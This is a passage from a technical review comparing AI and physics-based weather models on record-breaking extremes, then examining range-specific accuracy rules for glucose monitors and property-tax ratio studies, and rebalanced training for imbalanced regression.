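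Across all weather conditions, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had lower wind errors at nearly all lead times. On the record-breaking cases alone, HRES had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times. The result was the same for 2018.

The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record, and most of that error was underestimation. HRES underestimated heat and wind records much less, and its error for cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI forecasts have an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They infer this cap from the pattern of errors, whereas the ceilings of the river-flow networks follow from the networks' weights.

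"For high-risk applications, one should not rely solely on AI," Zhang said in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026). The researchers recommended running AI and physics-based models in parallel.

Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting cases by outcome favours models that exaggerate, so they also selected by forecast, keeping only the cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES still had the lower error, though on a much smaller set of cases. This version of GraphCast should have had an advantage, because its developers had fine-tuned it on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year.

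Zhang and colleagues also checked whether models were merely too cautious. They raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by up to 1.5 standard deviations and, at each step, calculated the share of predicted records that occurred (precision) and the share of actual records that the model predicted (recall). If GraphCast only needed to predict higher values, some upward shift should have brought it level with HRES, but HRES had higher precision at the same recall for all three kinds of record.

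These checks are stronger evidence than the errors on observed records, because they account for false alarms. But the main version of the precision comparison used different true values for the two models, ERA5 for GraphCast and HRES's own analysis for HRES.

### Recalibrating before scoring

In June, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* how much information each forecast contains after its biases are corrected. For each model, grid point and lead time, they converted every single-number forecast into a probability distribution, based on the weather observed when the model made similar forecasts. They required only that a higher forecast never produce a lower distribution. They then scored the distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which penalizes false alarms.

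This method does not penalize a model that is always two degrees too cool at some location, because the conversion removes the bias. On forecasts for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative models in most settings, and the ranking changed little as the threshold rose to record levels.

The conversion uses the same cases as the scoring, so the scores measure what a perfect correction could achieve in hindsight. This is a serious limitation for records, because a forecaster who wanted to learn the correction from past data would have very few of them to learn from. The 162,751 heat cases of Zhang and colleagues are spread over 244,450 land points, an average of less than one per point in the whole year.

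### The same records under several scores

The October paper by Biegert and colleagues, which Zhang co-wrote, compares the scores directly. It covers forecasts for land outside Antarctica, from 708 start times in 2022 and with lead times of one to ten days. The records again come from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017. The AI models are the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer model, Aurora. The paper scores all four models against the same HRES analysis.

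When only observed records are scored, HRES generally has the lowest squared error for heat, cold and wind, as in the April study. On threshold-weighted squared error, HRES is considerably worse than every AI model at longer lead times, and Aurora is generally the best. After recalibration, HRES loses its general lead and no model is consistently best. Aurora is best for heat records at ten days, and the differences for wind shrink as lead time grows.

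The counts for heat records explain much of this. The last two columns follow from the others:

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Frequency bias | Correct predictions per 100 records | False alarms per 100 records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 53 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 30 | 30 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 18 | 18 |
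| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 27 | 11 |

HRES predicts about one and a half times as many heat records as occur, and Aurora predicts fewer than half the number that occur. For every 100 actual records, HRES catches 26 more than Aurora and raises 88 more false alarms, or 3.3 for each additional record caught. Someone choosing only between these two sets of warnings should prefer HRES if a miss does them more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

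A score restricted to observed records leaves out the 99 false alarms. These false alarms account for 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted squared error for heat, whereas misses account for 58% of Aurora's.

Biegert and colleagues then measured information and miscalibration separately. The four models' forecasts contain roughly the same information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Most of the difference in the threshold-weighted score comes from miscalibration, which grows sharply with lead time for HRES. So a user who wants Aurora to catch more records could in principle issue a warning whenever its forecast comes within a degree or so of the record, though this would also produce more false alarms. As in the June study, this calculation corrects the forecasts in hindsight.

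### Why one simulation predicts more records than an average

These AI models output something close to the conditional mean or median, whereas HRES produces one simulated course of the weather.

Suppose that on each of 100 days, the best available information gives a 20% chance of breaking a record of 40°C. The possible temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38.3°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. Two models base their predictions on this same distribution. The first outputs the mean every day, so it never predicts a record and misses all of the 20 or so records that occur. The second outputs a temperature drawn at random from the distribution each day. It predicts a record on about 20 days and is right on about 4 of them, which leaves roughly 16 missed records and 16 false alarms.

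This explains why AI models predict few records. Van Velthoven and colleagues also point out that even an ideal mean forecast can fall further short as the margin by which a record is broken grows, so that pattern in the April study does not prove a cap.

Neither point explains why HRES had smaller errors on the records. Let $\mu$ be the mean forecast, $Y$ the actual temperature, and $X$ a simulated temperature that comes from the same distribution as $Y$ but is otherwise unrelated to it. On days when $Y$ exceeds the record $t$,

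$$E[(X-Y)^2\mid Y>t]=\text{Var}(X)+E[(\mu-Y)^2\mid Y>t]$$

The simulation is no warmer on record days than on the others, so it underestimates the records by the same average amount as the mean forecast, 2.8°C in the example. Its random variation adds to the error, so its root-mean-square error on record days is 3.6°C, compared with 3.0°C for the mean forecast.

HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on records. Its forecasts may lean toward extremes or contain information that the AI forecasts lack. The AI models may also predict values closer to the average than an ideal mean forecast would, or the values used as truth may favour HRES.

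A tendency to over-predict extremes could plausibly explain HRES's advantage on heat records. When Biegert and colleagues added the oceans and Antarctica, HRES's frequency bias for heat records fell from 1.52 to 0.36, and Aurora had a lower error than HRES on observed heat records at every lead time. HRES kept its advantage on cold and wind records. Over-prediction is a poor explanation for that advantage, because HRES's frequency bias for those records is close to 1 over land (0.95 for cold and 0.99 for wind) and not much different globally. Cold and wind records are therefore better evidence than heat records of a real strength in the physics-based model.

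### Two versions of the truth

Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to the forecasts for 2020 and changed only the dataset that supplied the true values. They used a coarser grid than the April study and records from 1979 to 2019, so this isn't an exact replication. The table gives root-mean-square errors at a lead time of two days, in °C for temperature and metres per second for wind. The record cases in each row are the same throughout and come from ERA5:

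| Cases | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against HRES analysis | GraphCast, against HRES analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All temperatures | 1.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| Heat records | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold records | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind records | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For temperature, each model has the lower error when both are measured against the dataset it is closest to, on records as well as over all cases. The main comparison in the April study measures each model against its own dataset, and gives HRES an error of 0.87°C on heat records and GraphCast 1.42°C. When both are measured against ERA5, GraphCast has a much lower error than HRES.

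When cases are selected by forecast, which model has the lower error also depends on the dataset used for the true values. In the 1,716 cases where GraphCast and HRES both predicted a heat record, GraphCast's error was 1.07°C and HRES's was 1.31°C against ERA5, but 1.09°C and 0.90°C against the HRES analysis. Zhang and colleagues used a single dataset to compare the operational AI models with HRES, and HRES again performed better, but that dataset was the HRES analysis.

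The two datasets often differ even on whether a record occurred. In this sample, ERA5 contains 7,754 heat-record cases and the HRES analysis contains 4,102, with only 2,548 in common. HRES's error against its own analysis is lower on the ERA5 heat records than over all temperatures, so many of these cases were probably not unusual in the HRES analysis.

For wind, by contrast, HRES has the lower error on observed records regardless of which dataset is used to select the records or measure the errors. But when HRES and the AI model both *predicted* a wind record, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all had lower errors than HRES against ERA5, and results against the HRES analysis were mixed.

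### Ensembles on heat records

A forecaster can avoid comparing a mean with a simulation by using an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible course of the weather. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. Physics-based models have long produced ensembles, and newer AI models do too. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because developers train them on the same historical data.

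Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested this for heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts for 2022, up to five days ahead. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not).

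When scored against the HRES analysis at a lead time of three days, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score for heat records that was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. The AI ensembles had a significant advantage at every lead time and threshold. Their probabilities were also about right on average, whereas 1.48 records occurred for every one expected from the physics-based ensemble's probabilities.

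Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. For London on 19 July 2022, for example, every member of the physics-based ensemble was too low even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. For Brussels on the same day, the AI ensembles at first predicted temperatures that were too high, but corrected this closer to the event.

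Part of this gap is a correctable bias. Weather services rarely issue raw ensembles, so Wessel and colleagues also adjusted the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical method, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The share of records that were higher than every member's forecast fell to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for the AI ensembles. But the adjusted ensemble predicted too many records, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the raw ensemble's.

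Wessel and colleagues also explain why HRES does well on observed records. On record days, HRES was warmer than the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases. They say this happens because a single simulation doesn't shrink toward the mean, and that it doesn't make HRES a better forecast. This explanation seems incomplete, because a simulation that differed from the ensemble average only by chance would be warmer about half the time, even on record days. HRES either ran systematically warmer than the ensemble or captured something the ensemble missed, perhaps because of its finer grid, which is also the grid of the analysis that supplied the true values.

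The AI advantage again depends on the dataset. Against ERA5, the results for the two AI ensembles were inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records at some lead times. Most of the AI deficit came from records that occurred only in the HRES analysis, on which the developers had fine-tuned the models. By contrast, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 in 2020 but was the worst model against the HRES analysis.

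Wessel and colleagues also tested the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, using each station's own records. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. Both analyses already incorporate these measurements, but neither AI model learned from them directly, so this is the strongest evidence for an AI advantage on heat. However, all the models missed many local records. About half of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, and 62% to 63% were above every member of the physics-based one.

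### Cold, wind and the source of the gains

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one on heat, cold and wind in 2022. They defined records by ERA5 for 1979 to 2021 and used the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table shows the improvement over the physics-based ensemble against ERA5, as a range over the four AI ensembles:

| Record type | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
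| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Cold | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |

For wind forecasts two days ahead, three of the ensembles scored 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. At ten days, two of those three lost their advantage for wind speeds far above the record.

The advantage for heat grew with the size of the record. For temperatures at least two local standard deviations above the old record, the improvement in two-day forecasts was 55% to 62%. But only 28 cases reached that level, and some of them probably belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also predicted such temperatures about eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5, which means that much of the gain came from the ensemble's false alarms.

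This seems to contradict Wessel and colleagues, who found that the same ensemble predicted too *few* heat records. The two comparisons use different grids, thresholds and true values, and local temperatures differ systematically between the HRES analysis and ERA5. A model's frequency bias therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also separated days with records from days without. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records two days ahead came from days without records, when it gave record temperatures less probability than the physics-based ensemble did. On record days, its full distribution scored 3% worse. For the other three AI ensembles, days without records accounted for 54% to 58% of the improvement. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, since people stop heeding warnings that often prove false, but somebody who reads that WeatherNext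 2 is "21% better on heat records" will probably assume that it predicts the records better when they happen.

For cold, by contrast, the average error score of WeatherNext 2 was about half that of the physics-based ensemble (0.38 against 0.74) on actual events where the temperature fell at least two standard deviations below the old record.

Switching to the HRES analysis again worsened the scores of the models trained only on ERA5. Three of the four AI ensembles then generally scored worse than the physics-based one for temperatures just above the old heat record, though they mostly regained an advantage at higher temperatures. The fourth, WeatherNext 2, did not show this drop; it starts from HRES analyses.

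### Can AI models predict what they have never seen?

The April study establishes that three widely used AI models predicted too few records in 2020 and underestimated those that occurred. The October study, which Zhang co-authored, found the same shortage of predicted records in 2022. Nobody disputes the April study's findings, but researchers disagree about the cause.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to extrapolation, arguing that the AI models learned from past weather and have no equations to rely on outside its range. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that a model trained to predict the mean would show the same pattern even if it had no trouble extrapolating. Both explanations can be true, and comparing errors on record weather can't distinguish between them.

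The ensemble results suggest that AI models can sometimes forecast beyond local records, at least for temperature. But a local record isn't always new to the model. A temperature London has never had can be ordinary in southern Spain, and a model that uses the same parameters everywhere can apply what it learns from one place to another. Zhang and colleagues themselves mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. The University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, in *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, also credits learning from other regions. Aurora's training data even included some of the records, because its developers trained it partly on weather from 2018 to 2020, after the period that defines the records.

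There is also evidence that AI models are limited in how well they can extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues cite work on FourCastNet, another AI model, which forecast the strongest tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included such storms. Wessel and colleagues accept that their own results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. They suggest more experiments in which developers remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and test whether it can still predict them.

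The choice of score is also unresolved. Biegert and colleagues concede that the threshold-weighted squared error arguably favours AI models, because these models were trained to minimise squared error. They call it an open question whether any score suits single-number forecasts of extremes. Ensembles avoid this problem, but each of the two ensemble studies relies mainly on one year, and neither examines gusts or the daily peak temperature. Gusts and peak temperature may matter more to a warning service than the temperature at noon and midnight UTC.

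Work published in November extends the question but does not settle it. *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (2026) examines the statistical correction of record probabilities, using forecasts from Pangu-Weather, WeatherNext 2 and the physics-based ensemble. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the wind, temperature and moisture in a forecast are physically consistent during 820 extreme events from 2022 to 2025. For tropical cyclone Meari, two forecasts differed by at most 10% on each of 15 ordinary error measures but by 9.5 points on the physics score. The benchmark takes its true values from ERA5, so its comparison of six AI models with the American physics-based model GFS may have the same home advantage as the comparisons with HRES.

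## How do existing accuracy rules treat rare ranges?

Regulators already judge some numerical estimates by range. They do this for glucose monitor readings, where the rare range is dangerously low blood sugar, and for the home valuations behind US property taxes, where officials want to know whether they assess cheap and expensive homes alike.

### Continuous glucose monitors

A continuous glucose monitor is a sensor in the skin that estimates blood glucose every few minutes. People with diabetes use the readings to decide how much insulin to take, and some insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically. Low readings are rare because people treat a low with sugar as soon as they notice it. But very low glucose can cause confusion or unconsciousness. If the monitor displays 200 mg/dL when the true value is 60, the wearer or the pump may respond with more insulin, which lowers glucose further.

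The US accuracy rules are in the FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). The FDA, which regulates medical devices, created the category after the manufacturer Dexcom applied for its G6 monitor in 2017. A manufacturer has to run a clinical study that compares displayed readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. For adults, the requirements are:

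| Displayed reading (mg/dL) | Small-error limit | Share within it | Large-error limit | Share within it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 70 | 15 mg/dL | over 85% | 40 mg/dL | over 98% |
| 70 to 180 | 15% | over 70% | 40% | over 99% |
| Above 180 | 15% | over 80% | 40% | over 99% |
| All readings | 20% | over 87% | none | none |

The required shares apply to the lower bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, not to the observed share. If 18 of 20 low readings are within 15 mg/dL, the observed share is 90%, but the lower bound is only about 72% and the device fails. With 180 of 200, the lower bound is about 86% and the device passes.

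Near the boundary between the two ranges, the 85% requirement for low readings is almost equivalent to the 70% requirement for the middle range, despite the higher percentage. At a blood glucose of 70 mg/dL, a 15% error is 10.5 mg/dL. If errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, both requirements then allow a standard deviation of about 10 mg/dL.

Two further rules allow no exceptions. When the device displays less than 70 mg/dL, no blood measurement in the study may be above 180, and when it displays more than 180, none may be below 70. The FDA also allows at most 1% of readings to show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute while it is really falling by more than 2, or the reverse.

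### Passing overall and failing at low glucose

The separate requirement for low readings matters because a device can pass the overall requirement with large errors on every low reading. Suppose 4% of 10,000 readings are below 70 mg/dL and every one of them is wrong by 25 mg/dL. If 92% of the other readings are within 20% of the blood value, the overall share within 20% is 0.96 × 92%, or 88.3%. With independent readings, the lower bound is 87.8%, so the device passes the overall requirement but completely fails the one for low readings.

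But the FDA groups readings by what the device *displays*, so a low blood glucose that is displayed as normal counts in the middle range. Suppose blood glucose is below 70 in 400 of the 10,000 cases. In 200 of them, the display is almost exactly right. In the other 200, blood glucose is 55 and the display shows 75.

All 200 displayed lows are then accurate, with a lower bound of 98.5%, which is enough for both low-range requirements. The 200 missed lows are counted in the middle range, along with, say, 6,000 readings from people with normal glucose. Each missed low has an error of 20, which is 36% of 55, so it is outside the 15% limit but inside the 40% limit. If 90% of the 6,000 are within 15%, the share for the whole middle range is 87%, far above the required 70%. The device therefore meets every requirement in the table if it does well at normal and high glucose, even though it displays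 a normal value for half of the true lows.

The large-error limit for the middle range doesn't offer much protection either. Of 6,200 readings in that range, 48 could be wrong by more than 40% and the lower bound would still exceed 99%. If all 48 were true lows, they would make up 12% of the 400 true lows.

Grouping by displayed reading makes sense because the wearer acts on the display, and because a manufacturer can't improve its score by exaggerating lows, since each false low counts as an error in the low range. But a manufacturer can improve its low-range score by displaying a low only when the sensor signal strongly indicates one.

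The labelling requirements partly make up for this. The label must describe accuracy by *blood* glucose, with separate ranges below 54 and from 54 to 70, and must give the rates of missed and false alerts. In the example, the label would show that the device misses half of the lows. But the regulation sets no maximum for missed alerts, so disclosure alone doesn't keep such a device off the market.

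It also does not set a minimum number of low readings, although the confidence bounds imply one. If all $n$ low readings are within 40 mg/dL, the exact lower bound is $0.05^{1/n}$, which first exceeds 98% at $n=149$. If one reading has a larger error, the study needs 236 low readings. Because readings from the same person are correlated, a convincing study needs more. The strength of the zero-tolerance rules also depends on the sample size. If none of 149 displayed lows has a blood value above 180 mg/dL, the true rate of such mismatches could still be 2%.

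### Finger-prick meters

ISO 15197 is the international standard for older home meters, which measure glucose in a drop of blood. Its main criterion, according to MDedge's *Performance Requirements for Glucometer Systems*, is that at least 95% of results must be within 15 mg/dL of the reference value when glucose is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% when it is 100 mg/dL or more.

The limits differ by range, but the 95% requirement applies to low and high results combined. If 5% of the test samples were below 50 mg/dL, a meter could exceed the limit on every one of them and still meet this requirement. A second criterion limits how severe these errors can be. It requires 99% of results to fall in the two least harmful zones of an error grid, a chart that rates pairs of displayed and true values by their likely effect on treatment.

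The fixed limit of 15 mg/dL is loose at very low glucose, allowing a 30% error when the true value is 50 mg/dL. For meters sold over the counter, MDedge reports that the FDA recommends 95% of results within 15% and 99% within 20% across the whole range. At 50 mg/dL, those limits are 7.5 and 10 mg/dL. ISO (2013) said the current version of its standard improves accuracy particularly for values above 75 mg/dL, so the revision did least for low readings, which are the most dangerous.

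Percentage criteria also set no limit on the size of the remaining few percent of errors. *Why specifications for allowable glucose meter errors should include 100% of the data* objects to this in its title. The FDA's ban on gross mismatches in continuous monitors is the kind of rule the paper asks for, but it covers only two combinations of displayed and true values. It doesn't cover a display of 170 with a true value of 50, which is equally dangerous.

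### Ratio studies of property valuations

Most US local governments tax homes in proportion to their market value. Few homes sell each year, so assessors estimate the value of the rest, usually with statistical models fitted to recent sales. They check the results with a *ratio study*, which divides each sold home's assessed value by its sale price. If cheap homes have higher ratios than expensive ones, the owners of cheap homes pay too large a share of the tax. Assessors call such valuations *regressive*, and call them *progressive* if the pattern is reversed.

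The main guidance is the *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2013) from the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO). The IAAO is a professional body, so its standards are advisory, but states can give them legal force. The *Indiana Administrative Code* incorporates the 2013 version by reference. According to Lucas and Wood (2026), Indiana's Department of Local Government Finance had received 91 ratio studies for the 2026 assessments by mid-May and approved 89.

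The older of two measures in the standard is the price-related differential (PRD):

$$\text{PRD}=\frac{\text{average of the individual ratios}}{\text{total assessed value}\,/\,\text{total sale price}}$$

Suppose an assessor values a \$100,000 home at \$110,000 and a \$400,000 home at \$360,000. The ratios of assessed value to actual value are 1.10 and 0.90, which average 1.00. The ratio of the totals is 470/500, or 0.94, because the expensive home has more weight. The price-related differential (PRD) is the first figure divided by the second, or 1.06. This is above the accepted range of 0.98 to 1.03 and indicates regressivity, meaning that expensive homes are assessed at a smaller share of their value than cheaper ones.

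A few very expensive sales can distort the PRD, and in a large sample the PRD can miss a small group of badly assessed homes. The Nebraska Tax Equalization and Review Commission traces the measure to the US Census Bureau in 1957. The accepted range has changed since the first IAAO standard in 1980, which, according to the Commission, included a warning about bias in the measure and treated any value from 0.90 to 1.10 as inconclusive.

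The IAAO considers the coefficient of price-related bias (PRB) more meaningful. It is the slope of a line that relates each home's ratio to its value, and a PRB of −0.045 means ratios fall by 4.5% when values double. The PRB should generally be within ±0.05, but the inequity is unacceptable only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies outside ±0.10. In the standard's example, a PRB of −0.115 with an interval from −0.155 to −0.075 complies. An \$800,000 home is three doublings above a \$100,000 home, so that slope implies a difference of about 35% in assessment level.

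Measures that compare price levels can reveal problems that a single measure of accuracy misses. The Idaho State Tax Commission (2026) tests categories of property in each county. In 2025, 43.2% of the categories failed the PRD test, while 9.8% failed the test of overall uniformity, which uses the average distance of the ratios from their median.

### Cheap homes and noisy prices

In *Reassessing the Property Tax*, Berry (2021) found in millions of US home sales that the cheapest tenth of homes in a jurisdiction had, on average, twice the assessment level of the most expensive tenth. In *Why Are Residential Property Tax Rates Regressive?*, Amornsiripanitch compared US houses with the same public services and statutory tax rate, and found that the effective rate was almost 50% higher for inexpensive houses than for expensive ones.

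The objection is that both the ratio and the sorting use the sale price, a noisy measurement of market value. A home that happens to sell below its value moves toward the low-priced group, and its ratio rises because the price is in the denominator. Even perfect assessments would therefore look regressive. Noise in the recorded outcomes produces this artefact in any table sorted by outcome, so the 2013 standard warns assessors not to compare assessment levels between price groups.

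How much noise would it take? Suppose that sale prices follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two thirds of homes sell within a factor of 1.65 of the typical price. Suppose also that the assessor knows every home's market value exactly:

| Typical gap between price and market value | Share of price variation due to noise | Assessment level of cheapest tenth relative to most expensive tenth |
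| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4% | 1.07 |
| 20% | 16% | 1.32 |
| 31% | 39% | 2.0 |

Noise alone could explain Berry's twofold difference only if a typical sale price differed from market value by nearly a third. That seems too much for ordinary home sales, but the table also shows that moderate noise can produce a difference that looks serious.

Berry concludes that measurement error can't explain the result, and attributes it to limitations in assessors' data and methods. Amornsiripanitch attributes a large portion of the pattern to noise in sale prices and 60% of the remainder to flawed valuation methods. He uses *instrumental variables*, a technique that replaces the noisy price with the part of it that some other variable predicts. This removes the artefact if the other variable is related to market value but not to the luck of the individual sale. Both papers find regressivity that noise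 doesn't explain, but Amornsiripanitch finds a larger artefact.

Another way around the objection is to group homes by something other than price. Avenancio-León and Howard (2021), in *The Assessment Gap*, grouped them by residents' race and ethnicity and found that Black and Hispanic residents bear a 10% to 13% higher tax burden for the same public services. Luck in individual sales can't easily produce this gap, because it doesn't determine which group a home belongs to. Just over half of the gap arises between neighbourhoods, and they find that assessments respond less to neighbourhood attributes than market prices do. A valuation that leaves out part of a neighbourhood's effect on price will be too close to the average, so homes in the least expensive areas will be overvalued.

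Even without noise in prices, the best valuation from incomplete records would shrink toward the average. In the example above, an ideal valuation that explained 61% of the variation in the logarithm of price would produce the same twofold difference. The cause matters to taxpayers, because an owner who sold cheaply by bad luck was never overassessed, while an owner whose house has a defect missing from the records is overassessed every year, even if no model could do better with those records. Better records would help the second owner, and better methods would help where assessors have information they don't use.

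### A new test for assessors

The IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026), a draft from May, would replace the older tests with a Vertical Equity Indicator (VEI) for deciding compliance. The assessor sorts the sold homes by an estimate of market value that gives equal weight to the sale price and the assessment:

$$\text{value}=0.5\times\text{sale price}+0.5\times\frac{\text{assessed value}}{\text{median ratio}}$$

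(The printed formula omits the second 0.5, but the draft's worked example fits only with it.) The assessor then splits the homes into equal groups, takes the median ratio in each, and calculates

$$\text{VEI}=100\times\frac{\text{median of highest group}-\text{median of lowest group}}{\text{median of all homes}}$$

A VEI within ±10% complies. Outside that range, the valuations fail only if the gap between the 90% confidence intervals for the median ratios of the cheapest and most expensive groups exceeds 10% of the overall median. The draft's example has 54 sales in four groups. The median ratio is 0.73 for the cheapest group and 1.15 for the most expensive, which gives a VEI of 49%. The cheapest group's interval ends at 0.85 and the most expensive group's starts at 1.00. That gap is 17.6% of the overall median, so the valuations are unacceptably progressive.

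According to the draft, sorting by sale price alone biases the result toward regressivity, sorting by assessed value alone biases it toward progressivity, and sorting by the average of the two reduces the bias. Bland and Altman's plots for comparing two medical devices use the same idea and have the same limit. Here, the biases cancel only if assessments and prices are equally noisy. With perfect assessments and 20% noise in prices, the VEI would still be about −15%, and a county with 3,000 or more sales would probably fail. With 10% noise, the VEI would be about −4% and the county would pass.

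The use of an estimated value was among the most commented-on points in the draft. According to the IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board agreed in July that the VEI is the preferred method but that assessors can use others, and a third draft was still to come. The VEI was not yet official guidance, according to the IAAO's *Ratio Studies Exposure Draft* (2025) page.

### Ranges, evidence and the burden of proof

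| | Continuous glucose monitors | Draft test for property valuations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the ranges | A federal regulator | A professional body, whose standard states may adopt |
| Boundaries | Glucose levels that matter for treatment | Equal shares of the homes sold |
| Cases grouped by | Displayed reading | Average of price and adjusted assessment |
| Figure judged | Share of readings within an error limit | Median ratio |
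| Rare cases needed | No stated minimum, but at least 149 low readings in practice | 10 sales per group |
| Effect of a small sample | Harder to pass | Harder to fail |

The glucose boundaries of 70 and 180 stay the same however many readings a study collects. The number of property groups depends on the number of sales, with two groups for 20 to 50 sales, four for 51 to 500 and ten for more than 500. A county with 500 sales compares its cheapest and most expensive quarters, while one with 501 compares its cheapest and most expensive tenths. If prices follow a bell curve, the same underlying pattern could give a VEI of −8% with 500 sales and −11% with 501. Equal-sized groups ensure that each has enough sales, but a wide bottom group can combine a few very cheap homes with many that cost more.

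Medians can also hide large errors. If an assessor valued half of the cheapest homes at about 60% of their price and the other half at about 140%, the group's median could be close to 100%. The VEI would then show no problem, even though nearly every assessment in the group was badly wrong. The overall uniformity test might not show it either, since it pools all price levels. The draft suggests also calculating uniformity within each group, but doesn't require it. Under the FDA's error limits, each of these errors would count, because overestimates and underestimates can't cancel.

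The most important difference between the rules is who bears the burden of proof. A glucose monitor fails unless the manufacturer shows that it is accurate enough at low readings, so collecting few low readings makes it harder to pass. Property valuations pass unless the evidence shows that they are unfair, so having few sales can help them pass. With ten sales in a group, the 90% confidence interval for the median ratio of valuation to sale price runs from about the third-lowest ratio to the third-highest, which may be too wide to reveal a large difference.

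The IAAO acknowledged in 2013 that, under its test of the overall assessment level, places with few sales and erratic valuations might never face a correction while better-run places did. It suggested collecting more sales or commissioning independent appraisals. If that isn't possible, an oversight agency can lower the required confidence by five percentage points a year, down to 70%, or act after five consecutive years of failing estimates.

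More sales help only if the assessor treats sold and unsold homes alike. Some assessors change a home's valuation to match its sale price, a practice called *sales chasing*. The ratios then look excellent, but they describe only homes whose sale prices the assessor had already seen. The IAAO therefore treats unusually uniform ratios as a warning sign.

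## Does rebalanced training repair the rare ranges?

Rebalanced training usually lowers the error in a rare range without removing it, and often raises the error in the common range. On AgeDB-DIR, Yang and colleagues got their lowest few-shot error by giving rare ages more weight and smoothing features across neighbouring ages. MAE fell from 13.67 to 9.98 years at few-shot ages but rose from 6.62 to 7.10 at many-shot ages. If 1% of a service's users had few-shot ages and the rest had many-shot ages, the overall MAE would rise from 6.7 to 7.1 years.

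### How the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to multiply each training example's loss by a weight that is larger for rarer targets. With *inverse weights*, an age with a tenth as many photographs gets ten times the weight per photograph, so all ages have the same total weight. On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, the only photograph in the emptiest bin would count as much as all 7,149 in the fullest, which is a problem if its label is wrong. With square-root weights, it would count only about 85 times as much as a single photograph in the fullest bin. *Label distribution smoothing* (LDS) calculates the weights from the effective density, so a rare age between two common ones gets little extra weight.

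Other methods add artificial examples. SMOTER picks training examples with rare targets and interpolates between similar ones. From two people with heart rates of 150 and 160, it might create a third with a heart rate of 155 and a wristband reading halfway between theirs. SMOGN also adds random noise. In *Hybrid Imbalanced Regression Through Unified Data-Level and Algorithm-Level Balancing*, Shahbazi, Mohammadi and Afsharchi (2026) warn that artificial examples can introduce errors or lead to overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of a few original examples. Interpolation makes less sense for photographs, because blending photographs of two toddlers pixel by pixel doesn't produce a photograph of a third.

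*Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* changes the loss itself, using the target-shift formula to correct for the training frequencies. Up to a constant, its loss is

$$L=\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\int \mathcal N(y';\hat y,\sigma^2)\,p_{\text{train}}(y')\,dy'$$

where $\mathcal N(y';\hat y,\sigma^2)$ is a bell curve centred on the prediction and $\sigma$ is the assumed size of the noise. The integral is large when the prediction lies among common training values, so the added term pushes predictions away from them. In the gym class, where heart rates have a variance of 225, the prediction that minimises the expected loss is

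$$\hat y=100+\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{225}\Big)\big(E[Y\mid x]-100\big)$$

With the correct $\sigma$ of 10, this stretches the conditional mean by a factor of 1.44 and gives back the raw wristband reading. A $\sigma$ of 5 would undo only part of the shrinkage, while 15 would overshoot, predicting 162 for a reading of 145.

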